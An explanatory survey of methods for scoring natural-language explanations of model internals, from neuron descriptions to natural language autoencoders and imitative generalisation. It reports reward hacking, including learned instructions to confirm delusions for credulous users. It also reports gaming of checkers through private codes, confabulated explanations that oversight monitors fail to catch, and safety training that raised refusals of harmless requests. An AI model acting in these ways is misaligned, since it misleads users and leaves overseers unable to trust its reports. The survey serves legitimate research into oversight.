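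The intervention test requires tasks that depend on the concept and that the model always gets right. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers ran the model on this sentence but replaced the neuron's activation with its value for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. The score is the share of swaps that produce the other sentence's answer.

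Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in this way, so they swapped groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the same concept, in tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as random groups of the same size. Neurons described as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons the researchers had chosen by how closely their activations followed the concept.

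That last comparison shows that it was possible to identify the neurons that mattered. In the first layer, swapping the 20 percent of neurons that followed the concept most closely produced 80 percent of the effect of swapping the whole layer. But for editing how the model handles verb tenses, choosing neurons by their descriptions would have worked about as well as choosing them at random.

This need not conflict with OpenAI's finding that correlation was a reasonable proxy for ablation scores. Ablation scoring tests whether the predicted activations can replace the real ones, whatever the neuron does, while Huang and colleagues tested whether the neuron does what its description suggests.

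### Scoring a description by a feature's effects

Some features are easier to describe by what they cause than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words connected with reputation. It activates in the various contexts where such a word is likely to come next. These contexts have no simple description, and the feature's description had a detection score of only 0.6.

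For these features, Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring. The model writes a continuation of a prompt normally and another with the feature artificially changed. A second model, the scorer, reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the description. In simplified notation,

score = average of log p(description | changed text) − average of log p(description | normal text)

If the average log probabilities are −17 and −20 in natural logarithms, the score is 3, and the description is typically about 20 times more probable after the changed text than after the unchanged text. Because the score is a difference, a description doesn't score higher for matching what the model would have written anyway. Paulo and colleagues found that this method explains features that tests based on activating text miss.

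More recent work suggests that the two kinds of test can still disagree for sparse autoencoder features. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents search a Gemma model for a feature that represents a given concept. For one concept, Portuguese, the benchmark adds the chosen feature to the model's internal activity while the model answers ordinary requests, such as writing a four-line poem, and measures how much more Portuguese it produces. The agents' features differed sharply in this effect. The benchmark also rates whether the model still follows the request, because adding a feature can produce the right language but ruin the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature had the strongest effect over 20 requests, and the model still mostly followed the instructions.

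Interventions also need a baseline. To change a feature, an experimenter usually passes the model's activity through the autoencoder, whose imperfect reconstruction can alter the output by itself. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each edited run with an unedited run through the autoencoder. It measures the effect on the language model, not on the small classifier whose decisions the feature was supposed to explain.

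Researchers can also use an intervention to generate the description of a feature. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), they give a model that handles both images and text a blank white picture, add one feature to its image processing, and ask it what it sees. Its answer becomes the description. Because the picture is blank, the description can't come from an object that merely tends to appear alongside the feature. But it describes what the feature makes the model report, and only a test on real images can show whether it also predicts when the feature fires.

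## What happens when rules are selected or trained to score well

Zhong and colleagues also used D5 to test whether a proposer could learn from its own scores. They reasoned that judging a rule is easier than thinking of one, so training a model on its own judgements might help it write better rules. They gave Flan-T5, an open model, small problems that involved describing groups of four texts. For each problem, it wrote several rules and scored them on the texts in the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned it to produce the highest-scoring rule directly.

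Zhong and colleagues found that training raised the average automated score from 0.22 to 0.37, but raised the score from crowd workers only from 0.07 to 0.10. The improvement in the crowd workers' score was probably real (p = 0.02), but it was a fifth as large as the improvement in the model's own scores.

Even before training, the checker overrated rules, scoring them about three times as high as people did. If that ratio had held, an automated score of 0.37 would have corresponded to a human score of about 0.12. The human score was 0.10, so training may have taught the proposer to exploit the checker's mistakes a little, but most of the gap between the automated and human scores was there before training.

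### Picking the best of many candidates

Choosing the highest-scoring rule also inflates its score, even if no model learns anything. Suppose the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, and the checker adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.08. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 0.10, and only 36 percent of their variation (0.06² / 0.10²) is real. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner's average lead over a typical candidate is

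| Candidates | Lead in observed score | Lead in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Picking from more candidates finds better rules but also widens the gap between the winner's observed and true scores. Testing the winner on new cases removes the part of the gap that came from a lucky sample, but not the part that came from the checker's consistent mistakes, because a checker that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again.

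In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce used selection to describe all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini first wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 sampled neurons, and a checker scored them by how well they predicted activations on held-out text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the highest-scoring descriptions, had the new version write 25 candidates for every neuron, and kept the best. They later trained a small Llama model on some of these descriptions, and it scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. The whole procedure cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

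The selected descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. This doesn't establish that the selected ones were better, because they were chosen for their high scores and the human ones weren't. Choi and colleagues call the two sets similar in quality.

Their checker was another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to predict activations from the proposer's descriptions. They trained a first version on randomly chosen descriptions, then a second on the descriptions the first had ranked highest. The checker was small and fast, but it may also have learned what the proposer's stock phrases usually mean. For example, if the phrase "technical terms" tended to describe programming neurons, the checker could learn to predict high activations on code when it saw that phrase, which a new reader would have no reason to do.

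### Training a model to match its own account

In *Self-CTRL*, the data are the model's own behaviour, so training can raise the score by changing the behaviour that the rule describes. A small Llama model states a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as those involving discrimination, and separately responds to a request of that type. Eight copies of the model then judge whether the response follows the rule. Four are told to favour a particular moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and four are told to reject one. Their average verdict is the reward, which can train the rules, the responses or both.

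Training only the explanations made them much more informative to another model. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the original model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the explanations. Compared with no explanations, the original ones increased Gemini's errors by 9 percent, while the trained ones reduced them by 81 percent. In another test, Gemini used each explanation to write requests that the model should refuse. The model refused 36 percent of the requests based on the original explanations and 92 percent of those based on the trained ones. Some of that increase may come from requests that were more obviously harmful, because the trained explanations often named extreme harms, such as creating a deadly pandemic.

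Training only the responses cut the success rate of attacks designed to obtain harmful answers from 15 to 0.5 percent and raised refusals of harmless requests from about 1 to 10 percent. The jury's score also improved, but *Self-CTRL* reports that the explanations now increased Gemini's errors by 29 percent. With both kinds of training, the explanations removed 66 percent of Gemini's errors, and attacks succeeded 3.5 percent of the time.

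The jury's score could also rise without the explanation becoming more useful. Models often settled on "be safe" as their rule for everything, until the researchers asked for specific criteria and added jurors with different views. Other rules moved to a different subject. In one example, a user asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over priorities. The original model wrote the policy despite a rule limiting what it would say about itself, and no juror found the two consistent. After explanation training, the model's rule for requests about human control of AI excluded only things like credit-card hacking and descriptions of suicide methods. The trained model still wrote the policy, and all eight jurors called this consistent, although they had been instructed to reject rules on a different topic. The new rule predicts that the model will comply, but it doesn't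 address when an AI should have authority over people.

A simpler experiment replaced the jury with a formula, which makes the results easier to interpret. The model learned to imitate coins with hidden biases and was scored on how well the bias it stated for each coin predicted its own flips. Training on this score raised the R² between stated and actual biases from 0.24 to 0.64 for coins not used in that training. A model trained directly on the true biases of the other coins reached 0.62.

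### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder trains the checker together with the proposer. The method comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic. Here an activation is the whole list of numbers that a language model holds for one token at one layer, usually several thousand of them. Training repeats four steps:

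1. The researchers run the language model on some text and record an activation.
2. A second model, the verbaliser, receives the activation in the place where it would normally receive a word. It writes several short explanations, each a few paragraphs long.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads each explanation and produces a list of numbers.
4. The verbaliser becomes more likely to write the explanations that led to the closest reconstructions, and the reconstructor learns to get closer to the true activation from the same words.

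The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model they describe. Each explanation covers a single activation, so it isn't a general rule, but the test resembles predictive scoring because a second party must recover hidden numbers from words. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

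If the two errors are 0.15 and 0.50, the score is 0.70. The autoencoders in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score does not require readable English. A fresh copy of the language model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and describes what a model might be thinking about at the point where each one stops. They train both models on these summaries, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During later training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from leaving this style.

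The explanations have helped researchers find problems. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to that language long before the model produced any of it, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers.

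### More useful explanations with more unsupported details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations became more informative during training, although the gains were sometimes small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. The explanations also contained many false claims about the text, at a rate that stayed roughly flat. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included a specific source that was not in the passage. Broad claims about a text's theme were more often true than names and quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more often true.

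Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and got a less favourable result (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, September 2026). They used an outside model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as the judge, and tested usefulness and truth separately.

To measure usefulness, the judge answered questions about a text using only the explanation. Some questions came with a near miss, an explanation of a closely related text with a different answer. For example, if the text says that Alice lent Bob a book, the near miss might come from a text in which Bob lent Alice one. An explanation that only mentions lending a book won't help the judge decide who lent it. Before the main training, the judge typically gave the correct answer two to three times as much probability with the right explanation as with the near miss. Within a few hundred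 rounds, that ratio had risen to between three and eleven.

To check whether the explanations were true, the judge split each one into separate claims and compared them with the text. In the retrained autoencoders, the text contradicted or failed to support 78 to 84 percent of the claims. For four autoencoders that Anthropic's researchers released, the range was 76 to 93 percent. Some of these claims may accurately describe what the model predicted would come next, which this test can't confirm. But unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved.

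A claim can be both false and useful. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then as two other names. All three were wrong, but a reader could still tell that the text was about to complete someone's real name.

In October 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether an overseer could use such explanations to separate true accounts from false ones. The reconstructor stood in for the overseer. It turned each account into numbers, and the account whose numbers were closest to the real activation was taken as the true one. This test favours the autoencoder because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser, and because a human overseer would not see the real activation.

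Across 40 conversations, the explanation of the right activation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. The experimenter then had another model falsify one, two or four claims in an explanation and leave the rest unchanged, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these versions in only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons. With one false claim, the original won 60 percent of comparisons across 35 conversations, and the 95 percent interval of 47 to 73 percent includes chance.

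This result depends on the original explanation being true. Lek and colleagues found that, for a released autoencoder of the same Qwen model, 93 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was also false, even a perfect overseer would have no reason to prefer it, so the autoencoder may do better than 60 percent on claims that are true. The test covered only one autoencoder and only claims that a person could check by reading the conversation.

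### Why reconstruction tolerates false claims

The reward depends on how far the reconstruction is from the activation, and a single false word hardly moves it. In the October test, the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. A falsified claim added 0.06 degrees on average, and an explanation of another conversation added about 24. The score compares lists scaled to length 1, for which the squared error is 2 − 2 × cos(angle):

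| Explanation | Angle | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22° | 0.146 |
| One claim falsified | 22.06° | 0.146 |
| Written for another conversation | 45.9° | 0.607 |

Training therefore strongly discourages an explanation that fits the wrong conversation, but it barely penalises a wrong detail. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the false claim. Training also doesn't require the verbaliser to choose between a true and a false statement about the same activation.

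Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the philosophical version of this argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that the words contain enough information to pick out an activation, but they can still misdescribe what the activation does in the model. Šekrst and Geld contrast the technical paper's caution with Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes activations as encoding Claude's "thoughts". A regulator who took this literally might treat an explanation as testimony, or the absence of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

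Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that true claims matter more. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false but relevant claim worsened it more than removing an irrelevant one. These differences appeared on average, but were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The results also suggest why false details survive, since naming the wrong Korean king still helps to identify a text about Korean history.

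### Rewarding something other than the closest point

Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Given a true explanation that the activation is horizontal, the reconstructor must still pick one direction. If it picks right, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. The average error is also 2 with no explanation, so the explanation gets no credit for ruling out half the possibilities.

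Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter. The verbaliser's reward combines the results over many noise levels, so it depends on all the activations that fit the explanation and not just on their average. These are the results for the three models:

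| Model | Training | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
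| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims and kept nearly all the usefulness, but the text still didn't support most claims. Lek and colleagues warn that the new reward doesn't require claims to be supported either, and that other differences between their runs may explain some of the improvement.

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked whether longer training makes explanations more useful for auditing a model. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. All their tests improved during the first 100 rounds, but then they diverged:

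- The explanations got better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to hide, and concepts that the researchers had inserted into its activations.
- They got no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, or at indicating the age of a blog's author.
- They got worse at identifying the method behind a maths answer and the period in which a book was written.

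Reconstruction kept improving throughout. An explanation has limited space, so a detail that helps more with reconstruction can displace one that an auditor wants. The hint result may instead have occurred because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing also built a version of the verbaliser that reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a summary of those at earlier tokens. For the last 50 rounds of training, they added a reward for claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged true. The version with both changes did better on most tests, and a larger share of its claims about the text were accurate. The same Claude model judged that accuracy, so part of the gain could come from learning what this judge accepts, as may have happened in D5's self-training.

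### Ways to game a score and how to catch them

The most obvious way for a proposer and checker trained together to cheat is to develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in early experiments without the warm start, when the explanations in some runs became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. A code can also hide in fluent English, so they rewrote the explanations and measured how much the score fell. Paraphrasing, reordering the points and translating into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. In the October test, a paraphrase by another model typically lowered the score by 2.1 percent of the distance to the score of another activation's explanation, while shuffling the words lowered it by 15.2 percent. The shuffling result isn't evidence of a code, because word order also carries ordinary meaning. But about 5 percent of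 the paraphrases lowered the score by more than 25 percent, and a person reading them could not have told which ones.

An explanation can also get most of its score by copying the input. Bazzani and Mossing built a version of the verbaliser that received activations from twelve consecutive tokens. The longest run of tokens that its explanations shared with the text averaged 11.2, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens of the text scored 0.64, while the autoencoder with this verbaliser scored about 0.8. The score from the text alone is therefore a useful baseline. Paraphrasing the explanations is not a substitute for it, because a paraphrased quotation still conveys what the text said.

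Memorised lists are harder to judge, because a list may be the best available description. For one neuron, Choi and colleagues' checker gave 0.86 to a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The next-best of the five candidates shown, about certain capital letters, scored 0.28. The list predicted activations on held-out text, and most of its entries contain "ab". But readers have to work out for themselves whether the neuron would also fire on "grab" or "tablet", which contain "ab" but aren't on the list. Testing the neuron on such words would show whether "fragments containing 'ab'" is a better rule.

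A single rule that leaks the label can win a selection. For example, "achieves higher scores" has a nearly perfect V for essays sorted by score. If one candidate in fifty leaks the label, a pool of fifty will contain at least one such rule about 64 percent of the time, and it will usually come first. A proposer trained on the winners will then learn to write such rules more often. The experimenter has to apply the label-naming baseline or a relevance check before choosing the winner.

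Claim-by-claim checks catch invented details, but rewarding a model for passing them can make it vague. Bazzani and Mossing first tried rewarding true claims throughout training. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the standard explanation wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The explanation from the model rewarded for true claims kept the Korean-language topic but named no institution, mentioning only an academic event or presentation, probably at a university. Its claims were less likely to be false but also less informative, even though the judge was told to give vague statements almost no credit. Limiting this reward to the last 50 rounds kept most of the detail, and the average vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. An experimenter who counts false claims should therefore also measure how much a reader can work out from the explanation, as Lek and colleagues did.

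The most general defence is a checker that was not used in training or selection. With Gemini as the checker, Self-CTRL's explanations turned out to have become less useful for prediction during response training, even though the jury's score was improving. DeepSeek had not been trained with the autoencoders, but it used their explanations to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 95 percent of the time, which would be hard if the useful information were in a private code. A new model can still share the old checker's misunderstandings, especially if both were trained on similar text. In D5's experiment, only human readers' judgements revealed how little the rules had improved. Human judgements are most useful if they are kept out of training, because a proposer trained on people's ratings can also learn to exploit people's mistakes.

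## Using predictive scores where people cannot check the conclusion

All the scores described so far compare predictions with known outcomes. But an overseer also has questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether a plan written by an AI system would do serious harm years later. One approach is to train a model on questions that people can answer and hope that it answers the others truthfully too. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, warns that the model may instead learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it has the information to give a better one. Truthful answering and imitation produce the same answers on questions that people answer correctly, so training on those questions rewards both equally.

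*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies how to get models to perform well where people can't reliably supervise them. Paul Christiano had earlier proposed a different approach. Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, called it imitative generalisation. A machine searches for a text that helps people predict known data, and people then use that text to answer questions whose answers nobody can check.

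### A text that people can predict from

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) uses the example of forecasting, where past questions with known answers help people answer questions about the coming years. If both sets of questions are small, a person can study the past ones and answer the new ones. If there are too many new questions, people can answer a random sample, and a model can learn to imitate their answers on the rest. But if there are billions of past questions, nobody can study them all.

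Christiano's solution is to have a machine find z, a few pages of background material that a person can take as given. For forecasting, z might contain methods for extrapolating trends, some assumptions about the world and estimates of particular quantities. It can also express uncertainty, for example that each infected person infects between two and three others. In the terms used so far, z is a rule or a collection of rules, the machine is the proposer and the person is the checker. The machine looks for the z with the highest score:

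score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

The sum is over all the known cases, where x is a question and y is its known answer. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person would assign to y after reading x and assuming z is true. P(z) is the human prior, or how probable people find z before they see the data.

The sum is a predictive score. A person who is certain of the right answer contributes log 1 = 0, and one who gives it a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69 (in natural logarithms). Adding the log prior, which is the new part, makes the score equal to the logarithm of P(z) times the probability of all the known answers given z. That product is proportional to the probability of z given the data, by Bayes' rule, so the best z is the text that a person would find most probable if they had time to study all the data.

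People can't judge billions of cases for every candidate text either, so models have to imitate their judgements. Barnes sets out the procedure:

1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and how plausible each known answer would be if a given text were true. They compare two texts or two answers at a time, because few people can state such probabilities directly.
2. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.
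3. The machine uses these models to search for the z with the highest score. People keep judging the texts that the search has reached, so that the models stay accurate there.
4. People use the winning z to judge answers to a random sample of the new questions, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

The imitating models learn what people would say, and never train on the true outcomes. Christiano points out that a fact about the data can therefore raise the score only if it is in z, where people can read it. (The reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder, by contrast, trains on the true activations.)

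### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them are familiar with dogs but don't know the names of all the breeds. They have a labelled collection, in which every husky is on snow, and an unlabelled one, in which some huskies are on grass.

Two rules fit the labelled photos equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The other is that a photo shows a husky if many pixels in its bottom half are white. Training a neural network on these photos does not particularly favour the wolf rule, so the network may misclassify huskies on grass. People find the wolf rule far more plausible, even if they have never heard of huskies. The choice between the rules therefore depends on the prior, and labellers given the wolf rule will probably recognise a husky on grass.

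When two rules fit the photos equally well, the prior decides between them, no matter how many photos there are. The prior has less influence if the implausible rule fits better. Suppose people give the wolf rule a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the snow rule 1 in 1,000,000. Some huskies look like other breeds, so a person using the wolf rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each photo, while a person using the snow rule gives it a probability of 1.

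| | Log prior | Fit per photo | Score with 40 photos | Score with 200 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf rule | −4.6 | −0.105 | −8.8 | −25.7 |
| Snow rule | −13.8 | 0 | −13.8 | −13.8 |

With 40 photos, the wolf rule is about 150 times as probable as the snow rule, but with 200, the snow rule is about 140,000 times as probable as the wolf rule. The snow rule becomes more probable at the 88th photo, because it starts log 10,000, or 9.21, behind and the wolf rule loses 0.105 on every photo (9.21 / 0.105 is between 87 and 88).

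This reversal is reasonable for the labelled photos, since snow predicts the label better there, but the snow rule gives the wrong answer for a husky on grass. The remedy is for the search to find a better candidate, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, and the huskies in the first collection are all on snow". Suppose this text also fits perfectly and has a prior of 1 in 1,000. Its score is −6.9 with any number of photos, so it always beats the snow rule, and it beats the wolf rule from the 22nd photo on. A person who takes it as given can still recognise a husky on grass.

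The human prior offers only limited protection against gaming. A person would give "yes if the ninth token is marked" a very low prior because it is absurd as an account of what activates a feature. But that penalty is fixed, while the advantage from exploiting a clue in the cases grows with every case. If no sensible hypothesis predicts as well, the absurd one will rank first given enough data.

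### When success on known cases carries over

Even if z predicts the known answers well, it helps with the new questions only if the patterns it describes still hold there. Two rules can fit all the known data equally well and still disagree about the new questions. For example, if all the speeches came from Republican-majority sessions, nobody could tell from them whether "I ask unanimous consent" marks Republicans or the majority party. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) similarly argues that two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways and generalise differently, so standard tests can't provide enough assurance of safety.

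For an overseer, the two rules might be "this system reports what it knows" and "this system reports what its overseers will believe". Both predict the same answer to every question that the overseers can check reliably. If the overseers initially find the first rule 20 times as plausible as the second, a million checked answers will not change that ratio.

Pope and colleagues tested their persona descriptions on other topics. This kind of test can show how far a rule generalizes, but only to topics where the outcomes are known.

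When the known data can't decide between hypotheses, the choice depends on the human prior. One objection is that people are bad at judging how likely even simple claims are, which is why they need science. Barnes replied that scientists also need a prior, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data and scientists prefer the simple ones. No better prior is available than the best one people can form with AI help, since people who thought a network's prior was better than their own could adopt it. This is a good reason to use the human prior, but it doesn't show that the prior is accurate. Most people know enough about dogs and snow to reject the snow rule, but they know much less that would help them choose between two rules about how proteins fold.

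The text must also contain the information people need to answer the new questions. Adding a claim that people consider 90 percent likely lowers the log prior by about 0.105, if the claim is independent of the rest of z. If the claim helps to predict at least a few known answers, the improved fit can outweigh this penalty. But a claim that matters only for the new questions does not improve the fit, so the search will tend to leave it out, and people will then have to answer those questions from what they already believed.

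Finally, the model that imitates people on the new questions has to do so reliably. Its training questions are a random sample of the new ones, so its average accuracy should carry over, but rare failures may not show up in the sample. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in a comment on Christiano's proposal. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 human answers, then answers 10,000 more questions, and each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous. There is a 90 percent chance that no disaster occurs among the 1,000 training questions, and a 63 percent chance of at least one among the next 10,000. Christiano agreed that the method controls only average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy. Testing for rare failures would still require something like z, because without it people wouldn't know which answers were good.

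### Judging the plausibility of a very long text

A text that holds everything a large model has learned could be enormous, and people would have to judge its plausibility in pieces. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) discusses why multiplying the probabilities of the pieces may give the wrong probability for the whole. For example, four sentences might say in slightly different words that a husky is a big, fluffy dog like a wolf, and a fifth might say "Tomatoes are usually red". Each has a probability of 0.9. The four husky sentences are nearly certain to be true or false together, so the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. Adding the tomato sentence lowers it to about 0.8, but multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.59. For a thousand paraphrases of the husky sentence alone, the product would be about 10⁻⁴⁶ instead of 0.9.

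Grouping related sentences wouldn't solve this. Irving expects that z would in practice be a neural network that produces statements on request. It could produce a series of statements that moves gradually from huskies to tomatoes, with no clear place to separate one group from the next.

Irving's n-way assumption is that people could judge small groups of n statements, and that some procedure could work out the probability of the whole from those judgements. This can't be exactly true in general. For example, with n = 2, suppose a fair four-sided die is rolled and the claims are "it shows 1 or 2", "it shows 1 or 3" and "it shows 1 or 4". Each claim has a probability of one half, each pair is true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last claim is instead "it shows 2 or 3", the probabilities of the single claims and of the pairs stay the same, but the three claims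 can never all be true.

Shah replied that AI debate could do this. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. One might estimate the probability of z at 10⁻³⁰ and the other at 10⁻²⁴. They would split z in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat until they reached a single sentence for the person to judge. Irving objected that the sentence's probability depends on the rest of z, which the person can't read, and that nobody had shown what such a debate would look like. Shah considered this an ordinary debate in which both sides may quote from a large reference work, so any obstacle here should apply to debate in general. Irving disagreed, because even if a procedure lets people judge one kind of question, there may be no such procedure for another kind.

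They also disagreed about whether an approximately true assumption is good enough. Shah expected that a capable enough system would eventually find misleading arguments that exploit the gap between the n-way assumption and the truth, unless the groups grew with the system's ability. Irving was not sure that the proposal works at all, but thought a large enough safety margin might cover the gap whatever the system's ability, just as a numerically stable calculation keeps its rounding errors within a known limit for every input.

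A system's answers to separate questions can also contradict each other. In an example Irving takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds readily to demand or price, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. Irving doesn't vouch for the economics. A system could recommend both policies in separate conversations, and each recommendation might look fine alone. Judging z as a whole would involve searching for such conflicts. Hubinger suggests letting a debater point out what its opponent would have answered to a different question.

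### The cost of going through words

Even if people could judge z, finding it may be harder than training a network to predict the answers directly. Christiano notes that the search for z may be difficult, that a model that must predict people's answers for any given z has more to learn than one that predicts answers alone, and that the search and the model have to improve together. Ordinary training adjusts a network's numbers in small steps in the direction that reduces the error, but Barnes notes that text offers no such direction. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people propose and revise hypotheses, training a model to imitate this process, and using that model to guide the search. Christiano was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve problems of this kind.

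The answers may also be worse than direct predictions. A person who has read a few pages about past forecasts won't do as well as one who has practised on them for years. Barnes adds that people recognise a dog breed partly by unconscious pattern-matching, which a list of features can't fully replace. Diagrams might help with dog breeds, but it is much less clear what would help a person apply instructions about protein folding.

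Barnes instead proposes letting z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A blind person labelling the photos from text alone would need z to explain how to get from individual pixels to edges, and from edges to ears. With an annotated network, they could read that the detectors for pointy ears, a tail and a fluffy coat are active, and conclude that the photo shows a husky.

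But the notes have to be true. A snow detector labelled "husky" would predict the known labels just as well as a real husky detector. The prior is supposed to catch this error. A person who saw that the "husky" detector responded only to snow, and not to ears or coat, could reject the note as implausible. To do this, people need to understand how the parts of the network fit together. The early GPT-4 descriptions of neurons are a poor precedent, since even the high-scoring ones were often wrong.

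Christiano later moved towards this version, concluding that z could compete with the network only if it were about as large and looked much like the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Christiano's main reservation was that this seems really hard and perhaps only restates the original problem.

In the original proposal, Christiano imagined z as a library of books, or trillions of words that another model would supply on request, which is far too much for anyone to read. Two AI systems would instead debate what to predict about a question if everything in z were true, quoting short passages to the person who decides. That person would need to understand only those passages. The answers would be only as good as the debate, and the debaters are themselves trained models. If they were trained only on questions with known answers, the method would again depend on how a network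 generalises to new questions. Christiano therefore proposes training the debaters on the new questions as well, which is possible because their training requires a person's judgement of the debate, not the true outcome.

Barnes argued that even if debate is necessary, z expands the range of questions that people can answer. Some answers depend on patterns across an entire dataset, and without z, debaters might have to go back through all the data each time they debate such an answer.

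### A predictor that explains itself

A simpler plan would be to train an oracle, a system that predicts the future and explains each prediction, by rewarding accuracy and penalising explanations that sound suspicious. This plan also combines fit to the data with human plausibility. It differs, as Barnes explained in reply to a question about it, because nothing forces the oracle's explanations to match the reasoning behind its predictions.

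An oracle could identify the huskies in the photos by looking for snow, but claim each time to have seen a large, fluffy dog like a wolf. Its predictions on the labelled photos would be perfect and its explanations would sound sensible, so it would receive the full reward and no penalty. But it would get a husky on grass wrong, and nobody reading its earlier explanations would have expected that.

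Imitative generalisation scores the text z by how well people can predict data with it. If z contains the wolf rule, people apply that rule to both the labelled photos and the new ones, and no hidden method replaces it when the snow disappears. Knowledge that a network has but can't put into a usable form doesn't raise z's score, which makes Barnes's method less accurate.

### Few experiments so far

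Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole procedure. In June 2026, a commenter on a post about a related experiment described imitative generalisation as theoretically promising but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on it.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran a related experiment in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how researchers score it instead of doing what they want. Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn a higher reward by changing its weights, so any such trick is stored there. Biddulph and Carroll left the weights alone and improved the model's written instructions instead. A second model read examples of responses with their rewards and proposed new instructions, and the procedure kept the versions that earned the highest rewards. The instructions resemble z because they are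 readable text selected for how well another party performs with it.

All three test settings had deliberate flaws. In one, the reward favoured agreeing with delusions, but only for users who trusted AI advice uncritically. The winning instructions explicitly told the model to check its notes on the user, then debunk the idea if the user tended to consult professionals and confirm it otherwise. Across the three settings, most instructions that led to frequent hacking described the hack openly. Models that had learned to hack about as often through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

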